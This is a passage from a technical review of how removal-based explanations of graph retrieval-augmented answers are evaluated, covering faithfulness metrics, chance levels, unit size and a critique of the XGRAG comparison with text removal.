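
The two studies define position differently. In KGRAG-Ex, both ends of the path usually come from the question, and the correct option may not appear on the path at all. In the *MissDiag* tests, the answer is an entity in the graph. The language models receive only the remaining triples. Removing every edge attached to the answer therefore also removes its name from the prompt, so a large drop is to be expected.

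The design also makes a smaller effect more likely for edges near the question, because this group excludes any edge that touches the answer. The test also removes fewer edges when the group falls short of the 30% limit. Removing these edges still improved NSM, which suggests that some of them were distracting the model.

Graph size also mattered. Averaged over the four ordinary language models, removing edges near the answer lowered scores by 26.7 points on the smallest graphs but 7.4 on the largest. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that small graphs offer fewer alternative routes to the answer. Such routes would be the graph version of repeated evidence.

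### Broken facts and second copies

There is more than one way to remove a node or an edge from a graph. In the KGRAG-Ex example, removing a node left the relations that pointed to it in place, whereas Li and colleagues define node removal as deleting those relations too. The table shows both kinds of node removal, and two kinds of edge removal, on the path from the Varn Bridge to Bergen.

| Removal | What the generator receives |
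|---|---|
| Ida Lund's name only | "designed Varn Bridge"; "grew up in Bergen" |
| Ida Lund and all her edges | Nothing |
| The label "grew up in" only | "Ida Lund designed Varn Bridge"; "Ida Lund, Bergen" |
| The whole triple about Bergen | "Ida Lund designed Varn Bridge" |

After the first removal, the generator would probably still answer "Bergen", because it is the only place left where anyone grew up. Ida Lund would then seem unimportant, even though removing her edges as well would take away all the evidence. Removing the label has the same problem, because the question already asks where someone grew up, so the two names side by side are probably enough for the generator to give the same answer.

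The fragments left after removing a node or edge from a path are also off-distribution inputs, much like sentences with words cut out. A model can then rewrite the path as a fluent paragraph, but it may fill in the missing name or relation, so the investigator would have to check the paragraph to know whether the fact was gone.

Even a clean removal can leave another copy of the fact elsewhere in the graph. *Less is More* (2025) merged similar entities in extracted graphs, and on two datasets performance stayed about the same with 70% fewer entities. Some of the merged entities were only loosely related, so not all of them were duplicates. Still, the result suggests that these graphs were highly redundant, which would make single-node scores too low.

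### Facts that never reached the graph

*A2RAG* (2026) uses the term "extraction loss" for entities, relations and details that never reach the graph. Removing parts of the graph cannot test the effect of this missing information. To simulate the loss, the study deleted random nodes and their edges but left the source text unchanged. Retrieval that relied only on the graph became much worse, but a system that went back from the graph to the source text recovered better evidence.

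That ability helps the system answer questions but makes its answers harder to explain, because the source text can hide the effect of removing an edge, as it can in LightRAG.

In some systems the generator doesn't receive the graph. The default system in *Structure Over Scale* (2026) uses a graph to select passages and gives only those passages to the language model. Removing an edge could therefore affect the answer only by changing which passages the system selects. On medical questions, this system scored 0.668 for answer correctness. The score fell to 0.480 when the model received node names and triples instead, so an explanation of that version would describe a different and less accurate system.

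### Models that tolerate a corrupted graph

A path can look like a chain of reasoning even if the model makes little use of its content. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this by altering every edge in a graph of everyday knowledge. Their question-answering models combined BERT with a separate network that encoded the graph as numbers. The researchers trained these models on the original graph, then gave them the altered version without further training.

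The table gives the accuracy of one of them, MHGRN, on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Graph | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Relations swapped between edges | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| Edges redirected to other entities | 67.0% | 52.2% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Relations replaced by a policy trained to preserve accuracy | 67.7% | 55.5% |
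| No graph, text model only | 62.0% | 53.4% |

On OpenBookQA, deleting nearly the whole graph lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. When Raman and colleagues replaced the encoded graph with zeros, accuracy was 66.4%, still well above the text model's. Most of the gain over the text model therefore did not depend on having the graph's facts at test time. On CommonsenseQA, the simple alterations removed the whole gain, but the trained policy changed the meaning of the relations and still preserved more than half of that gain.

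They also asked people to rate the paths that received the most attention from MHGRN on questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original paths scored about 0.1 for relevance to the question and answer, though the raters agreed only slightly.

This is a stronger objection to presenting a path as the model's reasoning than to removal itself. If a model ignores an edge, removing that edge should have little effect, and the edge's low score would be correct. A model can also give different answers with a corrupted graph while its accuracy stays the same, because the corruption can fix some mistakes and cause others. A removal test on individual questions would detect those changes.

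The result may not carry over to current systems that give triples to a language model as text. In the *MissDiag* tests, such systems lost between 13.3 and 21.3 points when edges near the answer were missing. Other systems tolerate large deletions because they have a fallback. *ARIA* (2026), a system for materials science, scored 0.753 with its full graph, 0.662 after losing 80% of the edges at random, and 0.467 without a graph. It relied increasingly on less direct evidence as edges were removed, so the small drop doesn't mean that the deleted edges were unused.

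Reversing the meaning of a relation, for example from "enables" to "inhibits", was the most damaging type of corruption tested on ARIA. When an edge is missing, the system can look for other evidence, but a reversed edge leads it to a wrong answer. An edge with a low removal score could therefore still do serious harm if it were wrong.

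## How the number and size of units affect faithfulness and ranking scores

Commonly used faithfulness and ranking scores depend on how many units the context contains and how much text each unit holds. One method can therefore outscore another because of its units alone. Comparing an explanation made of words with one made of sentences or edges requires a measure that treats both alike.

The calculations below use a 138-word passage of five roughly equal sentences, close to the average Wikipedia passage in the tests by Rychener and colleagues.

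### Measures that remove text again

One way to test an explanation is to remove the units it ranks highest. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, introduced two such measures. For an answer *R*, with *T* as the set of selected units, they are

comprehensiveness = *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − *p*(*R* | *C* without *T*, *Q*)

sufficiency = *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − *p*(*R* | only *T*, *Q*).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the units it identifies makes the answer worse. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that it should also have a low sufficiency value, because those units alone support the answer almost as well as the full context.

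The top-*k* log-probability drop, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to test ContextCite, is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, with the *k* highest-scoring units as *T*:

drop(*k*) = log *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without the top *k* units, *Q*).

This formula adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a long answer tends to produce a larger drop than a short one. Pan and colleagues divide by the number of tokens, which makes answer spans of different lengths easier to compare.

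The drop tests only the top of the ranking. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) tests whether all the scores together predict what happens when random sets of units are missing. For random selections *S*₁ to *S*ₘ, it is

LDS = ρ( *p*(*R* | *S*ᵢ, *Q*), sum of the scores of the units in *S*ᵢ ),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 if the sums put the selections in the same order as the actual probabilities.

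Merging units can change the LDS even when the text and method stay the same. In the earlier example of three sentences, C raises the probability of the answer by 0.30, and A and B state the same fact, which raises it by 0.60. Over all eight selections of these sentences, leave-one-out scores have an LDS of 0.57. If A and B are merged into one paragraph-level unit, the effects of the two remaining units add up exactly, and the LDS rises to 1.00.

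### Measures that need a reference

Other measures compare an explanation with a reference, such as the sentences that annotators marked. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of selected units that the reference also marks, and recall is the share of marked units that the explanation selects. Someone has to decide how high a score makes a unit "selected". Li and colleagues divide every score by the highest one for that question and then apply a threshold. The top unit always gets 1, so the explanation selects something even if every removal had only a trivial effect.

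Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and precision at *k*% need only rankings. For *M* questions,

MRR = (1/*M*) × Σ 1/rank of the correct unit

P@*k*% = (units in both the method's and the reference's top *k*%) / (number of units in the top *k*%).

All three measure plausibility unless the reference records what the model in fact used.

### Scores without any information

An uninformative explanation still gets a score, which often depends on the number of units. In the table, exactly one unit is correct, or one unit alone determines the answer. The table also includes AUC, the probability that a correct unit outranks an incorrect one.

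| Measure | Uninformative explanation | Five sentences | 138 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | Random ranking | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| F1 | Every unit selected | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| P@10%, rounding up | Random ranking | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LDS | The same positive score for every unit | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| AUC | Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A random ranking is equally likely to put the correct unit in any of *n* places, so its expected MRR is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)/*n*. A method that always ranks the correct word third out of 138 gets 0.33, which is excellent for words but lower than the expected score of a random ranking of five sentences.

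The gap depends on what counts as correct. If all 27 words of the answer sentence count as correct and the score is based on the highest-ranked of them, a random ranking of words scores about 0.40.

Selecting every unit gives a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, the share of units that the reference marks. The F1 score is then 2*p*/(1 + *p*), or 0.57 if the reference marks 40% of the units. An F1 of 0.50 would be poor in that case, but very good if the reference marked only 1% of them.

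Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small context can inflate MRR, and they add P@*k*% as a scale-invariant measure. But a random ranking averages *k*% only if *k*% of the units is a whole number. With five sentences, the top 10% is half a sentence. Rounding down leaves nothing to score, while rounding up leaves one sentence, so each question scores 0 or 1. The top 30% is one and a half sentences, and a random ranking averages 0.20 or 0.40 depending on the rounding.

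The result in the LDS row has a different cause. An explanation that scores every unit equally predicts that the answer becomes more probable as more units remain, which is partly true. When there are only five units, the number remaining is a fairly good indicator of whether the decisive one is among them.

AUC has the same chance level for any number of units, but it can still give small units higher scores. A correct word ranked 14th out of 138 has an AUC of 0.91, while a correct sentence ranked second out of five has 0.75. Reciprocal rank reverses this order, with 0.07 for the word and 0.50 for the sentence.

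Chance levels also affect how some published results should be interpreted. Rychener and colleagues' rank score is a reciprocal rank multiplied by 100. LIME scored about 50 with ten samples, while a random ranking of five sentences would average 46. A rank score this close to chance provides little evidence about words as units. LIME's overlap score of about 38 was further above chance, which is 20 for picking one sentence at random.

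A similar problem affects a measure in Walker and Ewetz (2025), *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. They inserted unrelated sentences into arithmetic questions, then counted the original sentences whose share of the total score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. When original and unrelated sentences alternate, as in their worked example, an explanation that gave every sentence the same score would get a perfect 1.0. The methods they tested averaged between 0.15 and 0.64.

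A simple correction subtracts chance and rescales:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

Suppose a sentence method has an MRR of 0.70 and a word method 0.50. On the passage above, their adjusted scores are 0.45 and 0.48, so the word method scores higher. The correction needs the number of units for every question, because using the average can give the wrong chance level. If half the passages have two sentences and half have eight, the average is five sentences, which gives a chance level of 0.46, but the correct level is 0.54. Random ranking is also an easy baseline to beat. Choosing units that share words with the answer may score much higher, even though this doesn't measure influence.

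### Removing equal amounts of text

Removing the top three sentences of the passage deletes about 60% of its words, while removing the top three words deletes 2%. A larger drop after removing the sentences is therefore weak evidence that they were the better explanation. The same problem affects Balanos and colleagues' comparison of sub-paths with single nodes and edges.

Pan and colleagues included random removals, which show how quickly the chance level rises. These results are for news summaries generated by Llama 3.1 8B, with 40 calls per explanation.

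| Sentences removed | Drop, random choice | Drop, CAMAB's choice | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.400 | 0.327 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.224 | 0.840 | 0.616 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.389 | 1.129 | 0.740 | 2.9 |

Removing five random sentences lowered the log-probability almost as much as removing the one CAMAB ranked highest. As the number of sentences increases, CAMAB's advantage over chance grows if we subtract the drop from removing random sentences, but shrinks if we divide by it.

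An investigator can instead remove the same number of words from each explanation. But whole sentences rarely add up to exactly that number, and removing equal amounts of text doesn't cause equal disruption, as Rychener and colleagues found with scattered words. If the score drops more when scattered words are removed than when whole sentences are, the broken sentences left behind could be the cause.

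Another solution is to plot the effect against the share of text removed and compare the areas under the curves. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for MExGen, removing up to 20% of the tokens. Walker and Ewetz remove whole sentences one after another and plot the remaining probability, so a smaller area is better in their version.

Such curves work well for long contexts but poorly for short ones. In a passage of five sentences, the first removal already reaches the 20% limit. Suppose removing the right sentence lowers the log-probability by 1. The area under a straight line from zero to that point is 10, with the share removed measured in percentage points. If deleting one decisive word has the same effect, the curve reaches 1 almost immediately, and the area is 19.6 if it stays there. The word-level explanation then scores nearly twice as high, although both explanations highlight the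 same fact.

The investigator may want to measure this difference, since the word-level explanation identifies less text. But then the area reflects both how precisely an explanation locates the evidence and how faithfully it ranks that evidence.

### Converting scores to one unit

If every method ranks the same units, such as sentences, the chance levels and the amounts removed are equal. However, the way word scores are combined into sentence scores can still change the ranking. Suppose one sentence contains a single word with a score of 0.50, and another contains ten words with scores of 0.08 each. Adding the scores ranks the second sentence higher, at 0.80 against 0.50, but taking the highest word score ranks the first one higher, at 0.50 against 0.08.

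Scoring a sentence by the sum of its word scores or by its highest word score can favour long sentences. A long sentence has more scores to add, and if the scores are random, a 40-word sentence is four times as likely as a ten-word sentence to contain the highest one. Averaging avoids this but gives a lower score to a long sentence with one decisive word.

The conversion also does not reward a method for finding the right word within a sentence, as in the comparison of GUTEK with LIME. The reverse conversion gives each word the score of its sentence, which leaves 27 words tied and impossible to rank against each other.

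For graphs, edge scores can be converted to chunk scores using the records that link each triple to its source. In KGRAG-Ex, a researcher could assign an edge's score to the chunk it came from. But a chunk can produce many edges, so the researcher would again have to choose between adding their scores and taking the maximum. Two chunks may also state the same triple.

### Testing generated sentences

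Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness to freely generated text. They choose a sentence from the original response and measure how much of it the model still produces:

sufficiency = retention with only the selected prompt sentences

comprehensiveness = retention without the selected prompt sentences

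faithfulness gap = sufficiency − comprehensiveness.

Unlike in *ERASER*, high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good here, because the formulas measure what remains instead of what is lost.

Rezaee and colleagues had models write biographies from lists of facts and measured retention in three ways. They used a separate model to judge whether the new text implied the original sentence, used an embedding model to find the new sentence most similar to the original, and rescaled the original sentence's log-likelihood so that the full prompt gave 1 and an empty prompt gave 0. The table gives the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B.

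| How the sentences were selected | Implication | Similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI, a small network that Rezaee and colleagues trained | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Text-only version of LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words with the response | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Word matching had the smallest positive gap for implication and by far the largest for log-likelihood. Rezaee and colleagues attribute the high values to shared wording. The ranking of methods therefore depends heavily on how the test measures retention, even with the same prompt sentences.

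The random gaps are negative because the random baseline selected only a few sentences. Keeping only those sentences preserved little of the response, while removing them preserved most of it. Selecting every sentence would give a log-likelihood gap of 1, better than any method in the table. So selecting more text tends to raise the gap, much as it can raise F1. Rezaee and colleagues keep every sentence with a positive score for the methods that use a model's internals or probabilities, so the amount selected can differ between methods.

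### Why removal tests favour removal methods

Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each unit, so it always scores highest on a test that removes one unit and measures the same probability. ContextCite has a similar advantage on the LDS because it fits its weights to the same kind of random selections that the LDS uses to test them. Methods based on attention or gradients don't use the results of removals, so a lower score may mean only that they measure something else.

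The choice of output measure adds to this advantage. Monteiro Paes and colleagues built explanations of news summaries with several measures and tested them with three. When the test used log-probabilities or BARTScore, which comes from a separate language model, explanations built with the same measure generally did best. Explanations based on log-probabilities did well in all three tests, so matching measures did not fully explain the scores.

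Rezaee and colleagues call the problem "circular evaluation". To reduce it, they used only implication to compare ESCI with methods that rely on probabilities or model internals. For Llama, leave-one-out had a slightly larger gap than ESCI, at 0.123 against 0.108, and a version of LIME that used log-likelihoods reached 0.149. Both methods therefore did well on a measure they had not used, but the test was only partly independent of them because it also removed sentences.

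A new output measure also cannot fix unnatural text. If a word gets a high removal score only because deleting it breaks the sentence, deleting it again in the test appears to confirm the score. Replacing the word so that the sentence stays fluent could expose the error, as could a test in which the true source of the answer is known.

The bias is harmless for some purposes, such as finding out what the model would answer without a certain document, where removing the document is the right test. It becomes a problem when researchers treat the result as a general ranking of explanation methods.

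### Matching the amount of text in citations

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to compare units, although it studies the citations that models write rather than the effects of removing evidence. Four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters received complete documents divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. They answered 585 questions and cited chunks for their statements. The text was the same at every chunk size, so the models always had the same information available.

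A model that cites two chunks of eight sentences cites far more text than one that cites two single sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore compare chunk sizes only among statements with similar volumes, where volume is the number of cited chunks times the sentences per chunk. For example, Llama-70B's statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences averaged 19.1 cited sentences with two-sentence chunks, 19.0 with four-sentence chunks and 18.2 with eight-sentence chunks.

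A language model judged the citations. Precision was the share of cited chunks that contained relevant information. Recall was 1 if the cited text as a whole fully supported the statement, 0.5 if it partly supported it, and 0 if it did not support it. The table gives the F1 scores for Llama-70B.

| Sentences cited | Smallest chunk compared | F1 | Best chunk | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 1 sentence | 0.507 | 4 sentences | 0.687 |
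| 8–15 | 1 sentence | 0.372 | 8 sentences | 0.667 |
| 16–31 | 2 sentences | 0.398 | 4 sentences | 0.677 |
| 32–63 | 4 sentences | 0.495 | 32 sentences | 0.688 |

In all 16 combinations of the four models and four ranges, the best chunk was larger than the smallest available. It had four or eight sentences in 12 combinations and 16 or 32 in the other four.

Chunk size also changed which model looked best. With 16 to 31 cited sentences, GPT-OSS-120B ranked last of the four models at two sentences per chunk and first at 16. Five of the six model pairs swapped places somewhere between those sizes.

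Even when the volume of text is matched, larger chunks are more likely to count towards precision by chance, because a chunk counts if any part of it is relevant. If one sentence in ten were relevant, independently of its neighbours, a random chunk would count 10% of the time with one sentence, 34% with four and 81% with 16. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They point out that it doesn't apply to recall, which considers all the cited text together, and that recall fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 settings. The fall in recall is good evidence that very large chunks hurt, but weaker evidence about how much of the F1 gain from single sentences to chunks of four or eight came from better citations.

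The matching also happened after the models had answered, so it may have paired different kinds of statement. To cite 8 to 15 sentences, a model using chunks of eight needs only one citation, while a model using single sentences needs at least eight, which it may give mostly for difficult or badly supported claims. Llama-70B produced 339 statements in this range with single sentences and 1,077 with chunks of eight.

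Wang and colleagues also report a result that avoids this problem. They chose one chunk size for each dataset using half of the questions, then tested it on the other half without matching volumes. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences, though this comparison did not remove the advantage larger chunks have in precision.

A removal experiment could use the same design with better control. The investigator could explain the same answer with every unit size, so differences between easy and difficult statements could not affect the comparison. To do this, the investigator could divide the context into units of one, two, four and eight sentences, then remove the top-ranked units until each version had lost about the same number of words. Removing randomly chosen units of each size would give the chance level for that size.

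## A direct comparison of text removal and graph removal

Balanos and colleagues compared how many model calls text removal and graph removal need, but not how good the explanations are. Li and colleagues compared explanation quality in April 2026, testing their system, XGRAG, which removes nodes or edges, against RAG-Ex, which removed words or sentences. Removing nodes scored highest on every measure. But the two systems differed in more than what they removed, and the labels used as the correct answers may have favoured nodes.

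### The graph behind the answers

XGRAG explains answers from LightRAG, a system by Guo and colleagues. The language model that builds LightRAG's graph also writes a short description of each node and edge, based on the passages that mention it.

For each question, LightRAG has a model write two sets of keywords. It matches the specific ones, such as names, to entities and the broader ones to relations, then adds the immediate neighbours of whatever it finds. According to *TRIAGE* (2026), the usual evaluations of LightRAG score only the answer, not the retrieved subgraph, so they don't show whether the subgraph contained the right evidence.

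LightRAG normally adds excerpts from the original documents to the prompt. Li and colleagues left them out so that a removed fact could not remain in an excerpt. Guo and colleagues had found that answers were about as good without the excerpts, but they tested broad questions about collections of textbooks and used a language model to judge the answers. Many of the XGRAG questions are about a small detail, such as a character's age, which the extraction step can easily miss.

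Leaving out the excerpts doesn't remove all repetition, because a node's description can state the same fact as an edge. In an example from the LightRAG paper, the description of "Beekeeper" mentions that beekeepers produce honey. If the graph also had an edge from beekeepers to honey, removing the edge would leave that description in the prompt, so the edge would look unimportant.

### From the graph to a score

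LightRAG merges two entities only if their names are identical. Li and colleagues therefore add a step that merges nodes such as "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch". This step links two nodes if they have the same type and the embeddings of their names have a similarity of at least 0.7. Each group of linked nodes then becomes one node, which keeps the name of the member with the most edges. Two nodes with quite different names can be merged if a third node's name resembles both.

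The system then changes the merged graph, one element at a time, in one of three ways:

- Node removal deletes an entity and all its edges.
- Edge removal deletes a relation but keeps both entities.
- Synonym replacement gives an entity a different name and leaves the rest of the graph alone.

After each change the model answers again. The importance of an element *p* is

Imp(*p*) = 1 − sim(*a*₀, *a*ₚ),

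where *a*₀ is the original answer, *a*ₚ is the new one, and sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Dividing by the highest score for the question gives the normalised importance:

Imp_norm(*p*) = Imp(*p*) / max Imp.

Elements with a normalised score above 0.5 count as important.

Because the formula compares whole answers, a change in the opening phrase could be mistaken for an effect of the removal. Li and colleagues told the model to keep its introductory sentence the same and set the temperature to 0, which makes the output less random.

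### Thirteen documents and a handful of questions

The documents come from the question-answering collections NarrativeQA, FairyTaleQA and TriviaQA. An appendix lists 13 of the documents, including "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", a Sherlock Holmes story and an article about the 2007 Monaco Grand Prix, and gives five sample questions for each. If these are all the questions, the comparison uses 65 questions in total.

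Li and colleagues used five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model built its own graph and answered from it. For the main comparison, they paired nodes with words and edges with sentences.

| Method | Unit removed | F1 | MRR | P@10% | P@30% | P@50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex | Word | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| RAG-Ex | Sentence | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
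| XGRAG | Node | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| XGRAG | Edge | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The abstract reports a 14.81% improvement in explanation quality. This is the relative increase in F1 score from 0.54 for words to 0.62 for nodes, an absolute difference of 0.08.

Li and colleagues also write that graph removal beats text removal on all metrics at both levels. This is true for nodes against words but not for edges against sentences. Edges lead clearly on F1 and narrowly on MRR, but sentences lead at 10% and 50%, and the two tie at 30%.

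Pairing nodes with words is debatable, because a node carries more than a single word does, including a description and several relations. If we compare nodes with sentences, nodes still lead in every comparison, but by only 0.02 at 30% and 0.03 at 50%.

The table has no confidence intervals. If the F1 scores of individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.3, a hypothetical but plausible figure, an average over 65 questions would have a margin of error of about ±0.07, nearly as large as the headline difference.

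### Words that score below chance

The precision scores for words are strangely low. An uninformative explanation should score close to a random ranking, which would average about 0.50 at 50% and 0.30 at 30%, but words scored 0.19 and 0.11. If both lists contained the same words, reversing the ranking would raise the score at 50% to 0.81, well above the 0.57 for nodes.

Word removal may really have ranked words in nearly the wrong order. Deleting a short grammatical word can break a sentence and change the answer, even though the word looks nothing like the answer. The scores could also come from a mismatch in how the evaluation counted repeated words. The description of the reference labels covers only nodes and edges, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Until someone explains these scores, they are weak evidence against word removal.

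At 50%, the other three units are within 0.07 of chance, so we can learn little about them from this column either. The nodes' lead at 10%, where chance is about 0.10, is much more impressive.

### What the reference labels measure

Li and colleagues had no record of which evidence the model used. They labelled each node or edge by its resemblance to the model's original answer:

rel(*p*) = sim(*a*₀, *p*).

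Elements with a relevance above 0.5 count as correct for F1. For MRR and precision, the same scores supply the reference ranking.

These labels measure plausibility more than causal influence. In the bridge example, the answer is "Ida Lund grew up in Bergen." The triple about Per Holm growing up in Malmö has nearly the same form, so it may get a high relevance score even though it has no effect on the answer. The triple stating that Lund designed the bridge is needed to answer the question, but it shares only her name with the answer. A faithful method could therefore score lower for ranking the design triple above the one about Holm.

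A method could do perfectly on this test without removing anything. If it ranked every unit by its resemblance to the answer, it would get a perfect MRR and perfect precision at every level, because the test uses that same ranking as its reference.

The labels may also favour short entity names. If the answer is "Bergen", the node "Bergen" matches it exactly, while a sentence or edge containing the name also mentions a person and a relation, which usually lowers its similarity to the answer. This could explain part of the nodes' lead, but it is hard to say how much without relabelling the data.

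Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on semantic similarity "may introduce inherent biases". They suggest labels from human annotators or language-model judges. These labels would probably be more sensible, but they would still measure plausibility.

### The gift that Della bought

The paper illustrates XGRAG with a question about what the gift Della buys for Jim is made of. The model answered "Gold watch". The node "Della" received the highest importance score and "Gold Watch" the second highest.

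The answer is wrong. In O. Henry's *The Gift of the Magi* (Project Gutenberg edition, 2005), Della buys a platinum chain for Jim's gold watch, which he inherited and has sold to buy combs for her.

Li and colleagues say the removals confirm that the two nodes matter, because the model hallucinated without "Della" and answered incorrectly without "Gold Watch". But the model's answer was already wrong before either node was removed. The explanation may still be faithful, and a developer could use it to see that the model had mistaken the watch for the gift. The evaluation can't distinguish a faithful explanation from a correct answer, because it repeats the model's mistake by treating "Gold Watch" as the most relevant node.

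A list of symbols in the appendix instead defines relevance as similarity to the correct answer. Under that definition, anything about the platinum chain should have counted as relevant, and this example would look like a failure. The experiment probably used similarity to the original answer, since the main text and the abstract both refer to that answer.

The example also shows a limit of MRR as a test of influence. "Gold Watch" ranked second, behind "Della", so the score for the question is 0.5 instead of 1. If removing "Della" changed the answer more, the method's score is halved even though it measured influence correctly.

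### Different contexts and different numbers of units

Li and colleagues describe RAG-Ex as a method for explaining systems that retrieve text by vector search, whereas XGRAG explains answers from a graph. The models therefore received different prompts and may have given different answers to the same question. The labels depend on the answer, so they may have differed too.

The number of units also differed. The subgraph for the question about Della had 21 nodes and 15 edges. A random ranking would have an expected MRR of about 0.17 for the nodes and 0.22 for the edges. If these counts were typical, the chance-adjusted MRR would be 0.66 for nodes and 0.55 for edges.

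The adjusted score for sentences depends on how many sentences the context contained, which the comparison doesn't state. It would be 0.28 with five sentences, well below the score for edges, and 0.56 with 40, slightly above it. Nodes would still score higher in both cases, because the adjustment can only lower a score and the unadjusted score for sentences is 0.61.

Text removal and graph removal also differ when a name is repeated. The name "Della" appears about twenty times in the story. If the whole story were in the prompt, deleting one occurrence would be unlikely to change the answer because all the others would remain. Removing her node from the graph deletes her entry and all her relations. A closer text equivalent would be to delete every sentence that mentions her.

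### Ablations on one story

Li and colleagues tested parts of XGRAG separately, using only one story, "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", and one model, llava-7b. The appendix lists five sample questions for this story.

| Version | F1 | MRR | P@10% | P@30% | P@50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node removal, duplicates merged | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Node removal, duplicates not merged | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
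| Edge removal | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Synonym replacement | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Merging duplicate mentions raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.71, which is consistent with repeated evidence hiding the effect of removing any one copy. This gain is nearly four times the main difference between removing nodes and removing words, and the text baseline had no comparable step. Some of XGRAG's advantage could come from merging mentions rather than from using a graph.

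Another analysis of the same story gives reason to distrust F1 here. Li and colleagues varied how similar two names must be before they merge. F1 was highest, at about 0.83, with a threshold between 0 and 0.3, compared with 0.79 for thresholds of 0.65 and above. But a threshold near zero links almost any two entities of the same type, so several characters could become a single node and the explanation would hardly distinguish them. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.7 because it gave the best rankings.

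Node removal scored 0.71 and edge removal scored 0.32. Li and colleagues explain that deleting a node with all its edges loses the most information and so produces the strongest signal. But as with the sub-paths in KGRAG-Ex, a larger effect doesn't by itself make an explanation better, and the labels may also favour entity names.

Synonym replacement did worst on F1 but best at 50%. Like the random replacement words in RAG-Ex, a new name may reappear in the answer, so these scores are hard to interpret.

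The choice of model also made a large difference. On this story, F1 for node removal ranged from 0.44 with gemma3-4b to 0.71 with llava-7b, the model used in the ablations. That range is more than three times the main reported gain, though Li and colleagues call the differences minor.

The paper also reports that XGRAG's advantage was greatest on questions requiring inference, where its MRR was more than double that of word removal. This result comes from the same story and model. Only two of the five sample questions require inference: how Goldilocks escapes and why the bears leave their house.

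### Agreement with centrality

As a further check, Li and colleagues compared the importance of nodes with their centrality. They measured centrality by degree (a node's number of edges) and by PageRank, which also accounts for how well connected the node's neighbours are. They report mostly strong correlations, but counted only the statistically significant ones.

In a small graph, this filter almost guarantees the result. With 21 nodes, a rank correlation must reach about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level. The paper classes anything up to 0.4 as weak, so a weak correlation in a graph of this size could never appear in the count. Readers need to know how many questions the filter excluded to judge how much the remaining correlations mean. The paper also grades strength by absolute value, so it would put strong negative and strong positive correlations in the same class.

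Some correlation with degree would arise anyway, because removing a well-connected node deletes more of the prompt.

A good importance score probably does not have to follow centrality either. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, studied a system that gives the language model both the text of a biomedical graph and a numerical encoding of it. They designed the encoder so that each node's contribution to its output can be calculated exactly. The nodes that contributed most were usually poorly connected to each other, and the nodes linking them contributed little.

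When only the 25 highest-scoring nodes remained in the text, the share of multi-hop questions with a correct first answer fell from 29.3% to 21.2%. Kor Sade and colleagues attribute the fall to the missing links. Their test also discarded every other node, so it can't show whether the missing links caused the fall, and the scores measure each node's contribution to an encoder rather than the effect of removing it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement with centrality as proof that an explanation is right.

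### What an explanation costs

Li and colleagues chose LightRAG because the original GraphRAG would be too expensive to run repeatedly. They estimate that an explanation takes one LightRAG query per node or edge, and that each query uses one call and about 100 tokens.

That figure comes from Guo and colleagues and covers only writing the keywords and retrieving from the graph. It leaves out the next step in XGRAG, where the model has to read the remaining subgraph and write a new answer after each removal. Guo and colleagues measured an average of 11.2 seconds per LightRAG query, against 23.6 for GraphRAG. At 11.2 seconds each, the original answer and 21 node removals would take about four minutes, which is still short compared with removing every word of a long context one at a time.

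### A fairer experiment

No replication of the comparison seems to have appeared since April 2026. The simplest way to improve on it would be to keep one prompt and one answer, and change only what counts as a unit. For the bridge example, the prompt could contain one sentence for each triple:

1. Ida Lund designed the Varn Bridge.
2. Ida Lund grew up in Bergen.
3. Per Holm built the Varn Bridge.
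4. Per Holm grew up in Malmö.

| Text removed | Equivalent in the graph | Facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 | Edge between Ida Lund and Bergen | 1 |
| Sentences 1 and 2 | Node: Ida Lund | 2 |
| Sentences 1 and 3 | Node: Varn Bridge | 2 |
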